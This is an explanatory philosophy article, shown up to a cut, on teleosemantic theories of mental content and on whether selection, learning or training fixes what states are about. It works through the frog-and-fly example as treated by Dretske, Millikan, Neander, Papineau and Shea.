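# Can a history of selection fix what mental states are about? Darwinian selection, cultural selection and training

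## What does it mean for a history of selection to fix what a mental state is about?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what a belief, a perception or a desire is about in terms of functions. In these theories, a thing's function is usually the effect for which past selection favoured things of its kind. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske worked out the first detailed versions in the 1980s. The selection may be Darwinian, but several versions also count learning, and Millikan's counts the copying of words and customs. More recently, philosophers have asked whether training could fix what a language model's states are about in the same way. Rival theories explain what mental states are about by present causes, consciousness, or the way an interpreter makes sense of behaviour.

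### Beliefs, desires and their content

Someone walks to the kitchen because she wants a glass of milk and believes that there is milk in the fridge. Philosophers call both states *intentional*, which here means that they are about something, not that they are on purpose. What a state is about is its *content*. The content of her belief is that there is milk in the fridge, and the belief is false if her flatmate finished the carton last night. Her desire has a content too, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the two states as differing in direction of fit, because a belief has to match the world, whereas the world has to come to match a desire. Different kinds of state can also have the same content. She can believe that there is milk, hope that there is, or (if she is shopping for someone with an allergy) fear that there is.

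A belief is presumably some arrangement of neurons, yet such an arrangement can be about the moons of Saturn or a football match played in 1966, as Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*. A natural explanation of why sentences have content is that people understand the marks on the page in a certain way. But understanding is itself a mental state with content, and if that content came from a further act of understanding, the explanation would never end. Some states must therefore have content that they don't get from other states with content, which philosophers call *original intentionality*. To "naturalise" content is to explain it in terms of other facts. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, asks that the explanation connect content to properties that are not themselves mental, meaningful or normative.

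In *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004), Peter Schulte and Karen Neander distinguish two questions. The *status question* asks what makes a state a representation at all. The woman's belief about the milk has a content, while the state of her liver presumably has none, although it is just as physical. The *content-determination question* asks why a representation has one content rather than another, such as why her belief is about milk and not white liquids in general. Most of the debate has been about the second question. The two are connected, though, because many philosophers follow Paul Grice in holding that nothing is a representation unless it could misrepresent. If they are right, a theory that doesn't allow for misrepresentation would have trouble with both questions.

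### The cat, the fox and the missing error

A simple first theory is that mental states are about whatever causes them. In its crude form, a type of state represents that an F is present if and only if every state of that type is caused by the presence of an F.

Suppose Joan has a type of belief that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox in the garden causes it instead. We would naturally say that Joan falsely believes there is a cat in the garden. The crude theory rules this out. Because a fox has caused the state, cats are not the only cause of states of this type, so "cat" cannot be the content. The content must instead be "a cat or a small fox", since the presence of one or the other is what always causes the state. There is a small fox in the garden, so Joan's belief is true. Anything else that ever fooled her would be added to the content in the same way, so no belief of this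 type could be false. Following Jerry Fodor, philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the contents become long "or" statements.

Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, uses a thermometer to work through several ways of loosening the theory. The alcohol stands at the 10° mark. If the glass has a small hole in it, the alcohol may stand there when the temperature is really 12°, so the height strictly guarantees only that either it is 10° and the glass is sound, or it is somewhat warmer and the glass leaks. Leaks are rare, so perhaps the content is whatever the state goes with most reliably. But the judgement "there is a tuba" goes most reliably with a tuba at close range in good light, and the judgement is not about range or light. Similarly, Shea points out that an inner state that roughly tracks predators may track a certain pattern of shadow on the retina much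 more closely. One could instead count only causes that operate in good conditions, but which conditions are good depends on what is being recognised, since recognising a tuba takes light and recognising a star takes darkness. It looks as if one must already know the content to choose the conditions.

Causal theorists have better replies than these. The best known is Fodor's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. Foxes trigger Joan's state only because cats do, whereas cats would trigger it whether or not foxes did. This one-way dependence is meant to single out cats as what the state is about. Shea objects that nobody explained where the dependence comes from, which leaves the suspicion that it holds because the state already means "cat". So the fox example refutes the crude theory but not more careful causal theories, though these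 still face objections. The philosopher of biology Justin Garson endorses Neander's remark that every plausible naturalistic theory of content seems to rely, at some point, on an idea of normal or proper working. If that is right, it makes sense to ask first what proper working is.

### Functions, and things that cannot perform them

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function, while the noise is a side effect, even though it is useful to doctors. Likewise, noses help people breathe and hold up their glasses, but only the first is a function (Garson 2019, *The Strangeness of Functions*). On the *selected-effects theory* (also called the etiological theory), a trait's history determines which of its effects are functions. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, gave an influential definition for the parts of organisms. By this definition, pumping is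 the proper function of an animal's heart if hearts pumped in the animal's ancestors, if their pumping added to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes, whether through their own offspring or through relatives), and if natural selection favoured the genes for hearts because of that contribution.

An effect of a trait is its function only if the trait was selected because of that effect. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, considers the coats of polar bears, which are both warm and heavy. Bears with such coats left more offspring, but only the warmth helped them. There was selection *for* warm coats but merely selection *of* heavy ones, so keeping the bear warm is a function of the coat and weighing it down is not.

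The clause about the ancestors' fitness also matters. Fruit flies can carry a gene, the segregation distorter, that disables sperm carrying the rival version of the same gene. In a male with one copy, it ends up in 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm. The gene persists because it disables rival sperm, but biologists do not call this its function. It isn't a function under Neander's definition either, because it does not help the flies.

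The pumping done by earlier hearts helps explain why later hearts exist, so the explanation doesn't require an effect to produce its own cause.

Because the function comes from earlier items, a present item can have it without being able to perform it. This is the central point of *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989). A diseased heart may be unable to pump, and a defective can opener may never open a can however hard anyone forces it, but pumping and opening cans are still what they are for. According to Garson, history alone determines which function a trait has, while the trait's present dispositions determine whether it can perform that function. Having a function therefore depends on history, as being a sibling or an igneous rock does.

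The main competitor is Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Millikan finds this illuminating as a description of how systems work, but she objects that it requires the part to be capable of performing its function, so a heart that cannot pump has lost its function instead of failing at it. Some philosophers reply that malfunction is only statistically unusual behaviour, and others that biology can do without the notion of malfunction. A case of Papineau's is a problem for the statistical reply. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, yet fertilising one is still their function, so simple frequency seems to be the wrong measure.

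### From failed functions to false beliefs

Suppose Joan's brain keeps producing this type of state, and letting it guide what she does, because of past occasions when a cat was present and the state led her to act in a way that suited cats. (For a concept like "cat", the relevant past is more likely to be Joan's own learning than her ancestors' evolution.) Then the state has a job that ties it to cats. A fox can trigger the state without changing that job, much as a clot can stop a heart without changing what hearts are for. The content is still "cat", so the belief is false when there is no cat. Theories differ on how the job determines the exact content.

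When a fox fools Joan at dusk, her eyes and brain may be working as well as they ever do. Her false belief is therefore less like a diseased heart than like a sperm that never meets an egg, which fails because its surroundings don't provide what it needs. The selected-effects theory covers both kinds of failure, since in both something doesn't do what it is for.

Defenders of the theory mean much less by words like "proper" and "malfunction" than critics sometimes suppose, although the words sound like praise and blame. Garson calls functions normative only in the sense that a trait can fail to perform its function. Schulte and Neander add that no "ought" follows from a statement about functions without further premises. To state the function of hearts is to report what earlier hearts did and what resulted, which is as much a matter of natural history as reporting that a rock was once lava.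 If the truth and falsity of beliefs rest on facts of this sort, and the functions don't depend on anyone's thoughts, then misrepresentation no longer looks like something that only a mind could introduce into the world.

Several kinds of history might supply functions. Darwinian selection gave hearts their function by favouring animals whose hearts pumped. Individual learning may also supply functions within a lifetime. In Garson's example, an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father and therefore keeps crying that way. Cultural selection may give functions to words and customs, which, on Millikan's view, people go on reproducing because of what earlier instances achieved. Deliberate design gives windscreen wipers their function. In an example from the handbook chapter *Function and Teleology*, they are on the car because they clear the glass.

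The French philosopher Edmond Goblot counted design as a kind of selection at the start of the twentieth century, according to Garson's *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2020). But design cannot be the ultimate source of content. If a trackpad has the function of moving a cursor only because a designer intended it to, that intention already has content, which is the sort of thing the theory set out to explain.

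### Two readings of "fix"

Something's history can make it what it is, or can merely be evidence about it. A banknote is genuine because of where it came from, so even a physically identical copy is a forgery. A car's service record is good evidence of whether the brakes work, but whether they do depends on the current condition of the pads and fluid. The brakes can fail even if the record is spotless.

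The claim that selection history fixes content can be read in two ways. On the *constitutive* reading, a mental state has its content because of its history, just as a banknote is genuine because the central bank printed it. On the *evidential* reading, something else determines the content and the history is evidence of what it is, just as a car's service record is evidence of the condition of its brakes.

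Teleosemantics makes the constitutive claim. Millikan illustrates it with litmus paper. Turning litmus red is an excellent sign of acidity, but it is not what acidity is. In the same way, she holds, a thing's present organisation is an excellent sign that it has a purpose, but having the purpose consists in having the right history. She accepts that if a cosmic accident had just produced a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, the double would have something just like a heart in its chest, but that thing would not have the function of pumping.

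Someone who accepts only the evidential reading thinks that a history of selection is evidence of what a mental state is about, but that something else fixes it. Schulte (2023), in *Mental Content*, surveys several candidates, including causal and informational theories, theories that appeal to a structure shared by inner states and the world, theories that start from conscious experience, and Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict and explain its behaviour by treating it as a rational holder of them, and that there is nothing more to having them.

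The constitutive claim could be true even if history is nearly useless as evidence of what a mental state is about. Biologists have argued since Darwin's time about why zebras have stripes, and have proposed camouflage, cooling, holding the herd together and keeping off biting flies. The biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues, who favour the fly explanation, even collected data on where tsetse flies and predators used to live, but the matter is still in dispute. If the selected-effects theory is right, the zebras' past settled the function of the stripes, whether or not enough traces survive for anyone to find out what it was. A mental state could likewise have a content that history fixed and nobody can now recover. The blog post *Selection is Inescapable* observes that even the theory's supporters rarely do "evolutionary deep dives" when they attribute functions. This is consistent with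 the theory, because people can identify a function without examining the history that fixed it, just as they can identify an acid with litmus without examining what makes it an acid.

History could also be evidence of what a state is about without fixing it. Suppose Dennett is right that content depends on present patterns of behaviour. We could still learn a good deal about what an animal's states represent from its ancestry, since ancestry did so much to shape the behaviour. But once we fully knew the behaviour, we would learn nothing more from the history. The accidental double would also have beliefs, just as anyone else does.

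In ordinary cases the two readings give the same answers, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. They give different answers when a state's present role has drifted from its past one. Imagine a state that selection preserved because it guided animals to water, but that now, in changed surroundings, reliably and usefully guides them to shade. On the constitutive reading, it still means water, at least until newer selection gives it a newer function, and the animals are usually mistaken. On the evidential reading, it may well mean shade by now, in which case a historian who infers from its past that it means water is mistaken. More evidence about the past will not settle which reading is right, because both sides can agree about everything that happened.

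Trained systems raise the same choice. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) contains the objection that any theory which grounds content in evolutionary history alone will struggle with large language models, since they did not evolve. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broader kind of history, taken from Shea's later work. On that account, an outcome of behaviour counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the disposition behind the behaviour, through natural selection, keeping the system in existence, or learning from feedback. The claim that training sets a model's standards of success in this way is constitutive. An engineer who studies the training data to guess what a model has learned doesn't need that claim, because she uses the training history only as evidence, which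 a test of the current model can override.

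## How do the main theories get from selection to content?

Even if the constitutive reading is right, and a history of selection fixes what a mental state is about, we still need to explain how to get from "selection favoured this state" to "this state means that there is a fly". Philosophers have proposed several explanations, and they usually test them on the example of a frog. The frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past, and quite often it catches a fly. Somewhere between its eye and its tongue, a brain state, which we can call R, triggers the snap.

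The example is loosely based on a 1959 paper by Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues. In a review of Neander's *A Mark of the Mental*, Martinez says that philosophers discussed it for two decades with hardly more biological detail than this, until Neander reviewed the science in 2006.

R might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that there is something small, dark and moving. It might also be about only the light that reaches the frog's eye. The choice affects whether the frog is in error when it snaps at a pellet flicked past it. If R means "food", the frog has misrepresented the pellet, but if R means "something small, dark and moving", the frog has represented it correctly, even though what it swallowed is useless to it.

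### Dretske: what a state has the function of indicating

Dretske begins with states that carry information, or *indicate* something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his definition as follows: R indicates that C is the case only if C is the case and the probability of C, given R, is one (so long as certain background conditions hold). A thermometer that reads 10° when the temperature is 12° therefore neither indicates nor "misindicates" that it is 10°, because nothing can indicate what isn't so.

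Mental states can misrepresent, so Dretske adds functions to his account. A state R represents a condition C if R has the *function* of indicating C, and R may fail to perform that function.

Dretske was most interested in how brain states get their functions through learning, rather than from a designer as a thermometer does. Suppose that an animal already has an inner state that indicates food nearby, and that pushing a lever when it is in that state gets it the food. Conditioning then makes the state cause the pushing, and does so because the state indicates food. As the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises the account, the state now has the function of indicating nearby food, and since it also helps to shape behaviour, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

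In 1986 Dretske himself found a problem with this, in some bacteria that live in the ocean. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field, and following the field takes them down to sediment with little oxygen. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes how real bacteria of this sort, on meeting too much oxygen, swim towards geomagnetic north in the northern hemisphere and towards geomagnetic south in the southern. Either direction leads them down. (The misfit of the title is a New England bacterium that swims the opposite way.)

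If someone holds a bar magnet in the right place, the bacteria will swim up into oxygen-rich water and die. This is misrepresentation only if the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free sediment is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they do so perfectly, because the bar magnet has changed that field.

Selection doesn't help us choose between these descriptions, because selection for one was also selection for the other. The bacteria have only one way of finding the sediment, so every ancestor that benefited from indicating low oxygen did so *by* indicating the direction of the field.

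Philosophers call this the problem of *distal content*. A state is at the end of a causal chain, and something has to make it about the distant thing at the start of the chain rather than a nearer link. The problem also arises for human perception, so we can't avoid it by accepting that bacteria represent nothing. When someone sees a chair across the room, the causal chain runs through light and her retina, but she sees the chair, since otherwise she would not walk over and sit on it.

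Giving the bacteria a second sense would not quite solve the problem. If they could also find the sediment by its darkness, one could still say that their inner state indicates "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske argued in 1986 that determinate content requires a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight or sound and can learn to detect them by smell too. On this view, the rat's state is about the snake rather than any fixed list of sights, sounds and smells, because the rat may learn new signs while the snake stays the same.

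On any given day, though, the list is finite, so one could argue that the state means "one of the items on today's list". Dretske seems to have allowed that it also has this kind of changeable content. Garson thinks this was a slip, because contents follow functions and no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to today's list. The rats have a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli learning happens to recruit. This seems right as far as it goes, although one could object that the function is still described in terms of stimuli and not snakes. Philosophers still disagree about whether the appeal to learning works.

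Another problem with requiring learning is that if only creatures that learn in this way can misrepresent, innate perceptual systems cannot. By 1988 Dretske had apparently given up the requirement as a general condition on content, while still holding that the kind of content that explains behaviour depends on learning. This leaves the problem of distal content unsolved for innate perception. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) concluded that Dretske's attempt to join correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory.

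The frog in the philosophers' example has only one way of detecting its prey by sight, and it does not learn. By the 1986 standard, R is therefore in the same position as the magnetosomes. Its function is to indicate something small, dark and moving, but equally to indicate a certain pattern of light.

### Millikan: what made using the state pay off

Millikan's theory, *biosemantics*, emphasizes how a state is useful more than what causes it. On her view, every representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Selection or learning has fitted the two to each other, and they may be parts of one animal or separate animals.

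When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. To work out what a splash means, we look at the past occasions when diving in response to a splash helped beavers, and so helped this response persist. We then ask what match between splashes and the world explains why diving helped. Presumably diving helped because there was danger at about the place and time of the splash. When there was no danger, the beavers only wasted energy. A splash therefore means that there is danger at the place and time of the splash.

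Millikan uses *Normal*, with a capital N, for how things went on the occasions that mattered for selection. The Normal case need not be the usual one, and for sperm it isn't, since most never fertilise an egg. Papineau, whose theory resembles hers here, imagines vervet monkeys so jumpy that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their "eagle" alarm calls. Selection could well favour such monkeys, because looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal. But the false alarms contributed nothing to the monkeys' success, so the call still means "eagle" even if most of the calls are false.

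On Millikan's theory, every representation also belongs to a family whose members vary in step with what they represent. Her favourite example is the honeybee's waggle dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of its "waggle run" vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees watch and fly accordingly. A rule that pairs each possible dance with a place explains the past success of their flights.

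The rule also covers new dances. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates Millikan's point with a dance at exactly 42.5° to the vertical. Even if no bee had ever danced at this angle before, the dance would have the function of sending bees off at 42.5° to the direction of the sun. This is a *derived function*, which the dance gets from the mechanism that produced it rather than from a selection history of its own.

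For the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that shoot out the tongue. Those mechanisms exist because they fed earlier frogs. The match between R and the presence of food explains how snapping fed them. Darkness doesn't explain it, since a dark thing without nourishment would have done nothing for the frog, and it didn't matter whether the food was a fly or an equally nutritious beetle. R therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

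This deals with the problem of distal content, because light and retinal images don't nourish frogs. It also avoids Dretske's requirement that R must once have guaranteed the presence of what it represents, since R only had to occur with food often enough for frogs to benefit.

But the frog needed oxygen as well as food for snapping to help it. Does R also mean that there is plenty of oxygen? Several of Millikan's interpreters reply that it doesn't, because only conditions specific to R count as its content, and the oxygen is there whether or not R occurs.

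I­nfected flies are harder to deal with. A frog that ate one may have died of it, and a frog that ate a healthy fly next to a crow may have been eaten in turn. The condition that explains past success then begins to look like "food that is not infected, with no crow standing by", and so on. Millikan replies that R could mean this only if the frog's visual system had the function of producing states that match so particular a condition. For that, something that reaches the eye would have to carry information about infections and crows, and nothing does. The reply may work, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can pick up, and it isn't clear that this was part of the theory as she first stated it. (Millikan herself rejects the common description of her view as one on which only the consumer matters.)

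Paul Pietroski made up a story in 1992 to show that Millikan's theory gives the wrong contents. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, which occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers are out of their reach. On Millikan's theory, B means something like "no snorf here", because the absence of snorf explains why using B was beneficial in the past, and no kimu ever represents anything as red. Pietroski finds this incredible, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

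Millikan accepts the result. She distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it, and asks how else a tortoise could think "chow this way", given that nobody can see nourishment. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that wanting to avoid predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. That is true, but a creature need not have the best available reason for what it does. The red flag example seems to show that "red" is the more useful description for predicting where a kimu will go.

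### Neander: what selection favoured the system for responding to

Neander thinks the contents we ascribe to perceptual states should fit how scientists explain perception. According to mainstream theories of vision, the brain first represents the surface features of things and only then, on that basis, represents anything deeper, such as whether they are good to eat. Her theory covers only perceptual states, not beliefs or desires.

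It rests on what she calls *response functions*. To respond to something is to do something because of it, and selection can favour a particular response. Martinez gives the example of melatonin, a hormone that makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better if they produce it when the light dims rather than when the light brightens or at random, so a mechanism may have the function of producing melatonin in response to dimming light. Similarly, the visual system may have the function of going into a certain state in response to red things, in which case that state represents red.

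This alone would not solve the problem of distal content, since a system that responds to a distant thing also responds to the light that comes from it. Neander therefore has two clauses. Let C be the distant thing and Prox-C a nearer link in the chain. A state R of a perceptual system has the content "C is present", and not "Prox-C is present", if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
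2. if selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to Prox-C, it did so because this was a means to producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

Food does not satisfy the first clause. The frog's visual system is not sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, and it goes into R just as readily for a pellet of the right size. Selection can only favour dispositions that some ancestor had, and no ancestral visual system was sensitive to nourishment. "Fly" fails for the same reason. Selection favoured the response because small, dark, moving things were usually food, but the system was not responding to their being food.

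The system did respond to a combination of size, darkness and movement, and to the light coming from things that had it. The second clause applies here, because frogs responded to the light as a means of responding to the things, not the other way round. R therefore means that there is something small, dark and moving. By similar reasoning, the kimu represent red.

Neander's account still allows the frog to be wrong, although snapping at a pellet no longer counts as an error. A frog with damage to the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and on her account its visual states then misrepresent what is there.

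Neander worked out the details for toads, which have a cluster of midbrain cells, known as T5(2), that worms reliably activate. On her view, activity in these cells means that a small, elongated object is moving in the direction of its longest axis. The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* identifies two principles in her argument: a perceptual representation must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and the brain must extract visual content from the retinas by later processing.

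Schulte found a case in which the second clause seems to make a state represent hidden properties after all. In the example, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads, which need potassium, snap at these insects only when they are red. Unlike nourishment in the original example, the potassium does cause the toad's state, by way of the redness. The toads also respond to redness as a means of responding to potassium. By Neander's clauses, then, the state should mean "potassium-rich snack" and not "red speck". According to Garson, she has to change her solution or accept that perception can represent hidden properties.

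Martinez questions the notion of cause, arguing that which property of a thing caused a response often depends on the context in which someone asks. Lettvin and his colleagues themselves wrote of "a system for detecting an accessible bug". Martinez also notes that Millikan already recognised functions of Neander's kind. Her example was the chameleon, whose skin has a mechanism for matching its colour to whatever the animal is sitting on. So Millikan and Neander agree about which functions exist but disagree about which of them fix content.

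Another problem is that some states aren't caused by what they represent. The standard example is a thought about tomorrow, since tomorrow doesn't cause it. Such thoughts lie outside a theory of perception, but a similar problem arises within perception, because some visual cues to distance vary with distance without being caused by it. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier compares Neander's causal theory with a version on which a state's function is to *vary with* what it represents.

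### Papineau: desires first

The frog presumably has no beliefs or desires. Papineau's best-known theory is about creatures that do, and it starts with desires. On this theory, the content of a desire is the effect for which selection favoured that desire, or the ability to form desires of that type. The effect is one that improved our ancestors' fitness if the selection was Darwinian, or one that rewarded the person in the past if it was individual learning.

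Suppose a hungry man goes to the fridge. He has a type of desire that selection favoured because it led people to get food, so getting food would satisfy it. This desire and a belief together send him to the fridge. Papineau works out what the belief is about by asking which condition would guarantee that the action satisfies the desire. Going to the fridge will get the man food if there is food in it, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge. If his flatmate has eaten everything, the belief is false and he stays hungry.

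But his desire has many effects. It moves his legs, gets food into his mouth, supplies him with nutrients and eventually improves his fitness. Why is it a desire for food and not for nutrients or descendants? Papineau answers with the notion of a *specific function*, the most immediate effect that a component is there to produce as part of a larger system. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but its specific function is to pump, and it has still done that if oxygen fails to circulate because the lungs have stopped working. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if the stomach then malfunctions. This excludes the later effects. It less clearly excludes the earlier ones, such as the movement of the man's legs, and it is controversial whether it removes the indeterminacy altogether.

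The account of belief has its own difficulties. The man's trip also depends on his beliefs about where the fridge is, where he is and what he can do. Papineau therefore applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs and finds the content of a single belief by comparing the sets it belongs to. But even if all the man's beliefs are true, he can still fail. Gravity has to keep working, for example, and he may have no belief about that. The definition seems to need changing, and there is no agreement about how.

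False beliefs can also succeed by luck. In an example of Papineau's, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey satisfies its thirst, but its belief has not done its specific job of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, so the lucky success does not make the belief true.

Critics also object that if the content of a desire is an effect that earlier desires of its type had, some desires should not have the content they plainly have. If John is the first person to want to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, there has been no selection for his desire. Some people want to kill themselves, although doing so has never improved anyone's fitness or rewarded anyone. And people want sunny weather, or want to change the past, although the desire can do nothing to bring about what would satisfy it.

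Papineau can reply that desires are made up of concepts. Some basic desires and beliefs get their content directly from selection. The concepts in them get their content from the part they play there, and people can recombine these concepts into desires that selection has never favoured. On this view, John's desire is about a phone because it contains the concept of a phone, just as a new sentence has a meaning because its words do. The reply is promising, since any theory has to explain how people can think endlessly many new thoughts. But it is only a sketch until someone explains how a concept gets one definite content from the successes and failures of whole beliefs and desires.

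### States that describe, direct or do both

Millikan treats odd desires differently. She calls a desire a *directive* representation because, like a blueprint, it has the function of guiding the mechanisms that use it to bring about what it represents. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, points out that desires have this function even though most of them may never come true and some, such as the desire to square the circle, can't. The function depends on the cases in which our systems for forming and using desires worked in the way that led to their survival. In those cases, the systems produced desires that it would benefit the person to fulfil, and then moved the person to fulfil them.

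A particular desire can get a derived function from these systems, much as a pattern on a chameleon's skin gets the function of hiding the animal even if no chameleon has had that pattern before. Millikan's example is the desire to climb Mount Everest backward. The comparison better supports the claim that such a desire has a function than any claim about its exact content. We know the rule that links a chameleon's colours to its surroundings, and for desires we would need a similar rule linking each one to what would satisfy it.

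According to Millikan, beliefs are *descriptive* because a certain condition must hold for their use to work in the Normal way. A belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help its owner stay dry or work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. For the belief to serve either purpose in the Normal way, there must be an umbrella in the closet.

Some representations both describe and direct. Millikan calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call's function is to get the chicks to come and eat, so it has a directive content, roughly "come here and eat". It performs this function in the Normal way only if there is food where the hen is, so it also has a descriptive content, roughly "there is food here". Presumably the call makes the chicks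 run directly, without their first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and drawing a conclusion.

Millikan argues that such states are more primitive than beliefs and desires. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, and a pure goal only by combining it with facts, so it must be able to make inferences to use either one. The bee dance also has both sides, since it indicates where the nectar is and sends the bees there. R looks like another example, because it is tied so directly to the snap. If so, it means both "frog food there" and something like "snap there", and the debate about the frog has mostly been about the first of these meanings.

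She suspects that people still have states of this kind. If someone intends to go to the dentist on Friday, the intention directs them to go, and they can also use it as information about Friday when they plan the rest of their week. Storing the same thing in the brain again as a separate belief would be wasteful.

Papineau used to doubt that creatures without beliefs and desires have states with determinate content. In 2016 he proposed a more general formula, of which the account of beliefs and desires is a special case. If a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve some end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. For the frog, B is the snap, and if E is getting food, C is that there is food within reach. But this answer depends on what we take the specific purpose of the snapping mechanism to be. If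 its purpose is only to catch whatever is in front of it, and the stomach handles nutrition, R could mean just that there is something to catch.

### Shea: robust outcomes, stabilised functions and exploitable relations

Shea's theory instead covers the inner states that cognitive scientists cite when they explain, say, how the brain steers an arm towards a cup. He sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires. He also does without a separate producer and consumer, because the parts of many brain systems are so interconnected that it would be hard to tell the two apart.

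On his view, this kind of representation arises where three features occur together. One is that the system produces some outcome *robustly*, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only in response to a change in temperature fails this test, but it barely passes if it also closes them in response to a change in light.

The outcome must also be *stabilised* by one of the histories that Shea accepts as setting a standard of success: natural selection (including selection on culturally transmitted traits), learning from feedback, or helping an individual organism to stay alive. A child who claps because clapping has made a parent smile has behaviour with the function of making the parent smile, whatever happened in evolution. Staying alive is Shea's addition to the usual list. When the bacterium *E. coli* detects a rising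 concentration of a harmful chemical, it tumbles and swims off in a random new direction. Part of the reason why it is still there to tumble today is that it tumbled before. (Deliberate design can stand in for stabilisation, though not in an explanation of original content.)

These processes can conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres. Pressing the lever then has a new function, acquired through learning, even though it does not help the rat survive or reproduce.

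Finally, the mechanism behind the outcome must contain parts that stand in *exploitable relations* to the environment. Often the relation is a correlation. One thing's being F carries correlational information about another's being G if it makes a difference to the probability:

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb)

This is a much weaker requirement than Dretske's probability of one. But an exploitable correlation also has to extend to new cases for the same underlying reason. Suppose someone falls ill after eating meat with a certain green tinge, which is a sign of bacteria, and then avoids leaves of the same shade. If the leaves happen to be poisonous for a different reason, she is right to avoid them only by accident. In other systems, the exploitable relation is structural, with relations among inner states mirroring relations among things outside, as on a map.

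Shea shows how the three features fit together with a toy vehicle that moves along a line. One inner register, r, varies with the vehicle's position, and another, t, holds a fixed target value. The vehicle computes the difference

δ = t − r

and uses it to set the speed of its wheels, so that it heads for a location T and stops there. It gets to T from different starting points and returns if someone pushes it away, so reaching T is a robust outcome. Now put a power source at T. Reaching T has recharged the vehicle and so kept it running, which stabilises the outcome. And r and δ correlate with the vehicle's position and its distance from T, which is how it manages to get there. We can then explain its successes by saying that r represents its position correctly. If noise disturbs r and the vehicle stops somewhere else, misrepresentation explains the failure.

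On Shea's account, the frog represents something only if its snapping is robust, which it would not be if a single type of input triggered a single fixed movement. Real frogs' snapping probably is robust, since they have to catch prey in different places and conditions. The stabilised outcome is then presumably getting food. R correlates both with small, dark, moving things and with food, but the correlation with food explains more directly why snapping feeds the frog. The other correlation helps to explain it only because such things are usually food. This favours "food", or something close to it, as the content of R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Shea's way of determining content resembles Millikan's and Papineau's. It may therefore share their problem with infected flies. Some critics also object that his conditions are too easy to meet, so that too many systems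 count as having representations.

The table applies each theory to R, treating R as a description of what is there. Philosophers also dispute whether selection singles out any one of these contents, and some avoid part of this dispute by using functions that don't depend on history.

| Theory | What R means | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (1986) | Unsettled between something small, dark and moving and the light that comes from it, unless the frog can learn new signs of prey | Not clearly |
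| Millikan | There is frog food here now | Yes |
| Neander | There is something small, dark and moving | No |
| Papineau (2016) | Probably that there is food, if the mechanism's specific purpose is to get food | Yes, on that assumption |
| Shea (2018) | Probably that there is food, if the snap is robust enough to involve representation | Yes, on that assumption |

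## Does selection settle on one content rather than several?

Millikan and Neander agree about what happened to earlier frogs, yet Millikan concludes that R means "frog food" and Neander that it means "something small, dark and moving". Perhaps one of them has drawn the wrong conclusion from the history, or the history might leave both contents open, in which case something besides selection has to determine which one R has. Fodor gave one argument for the second possibility, and Neander's work on functions suggests another.

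### Properties that occur together

In 1990, Fodor argued from a simplified case in which every fly near the frog is small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. The frog then gets the same meals whether it snaps at flies or at small, dark, moving things. So if selection favoured the frog's mechanism for detecting flies, it seems to have equally favoured it for detecting small, dark, moving things. We could describe the function either way, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if the content depends on which description we choose, nobody has naturalised it.

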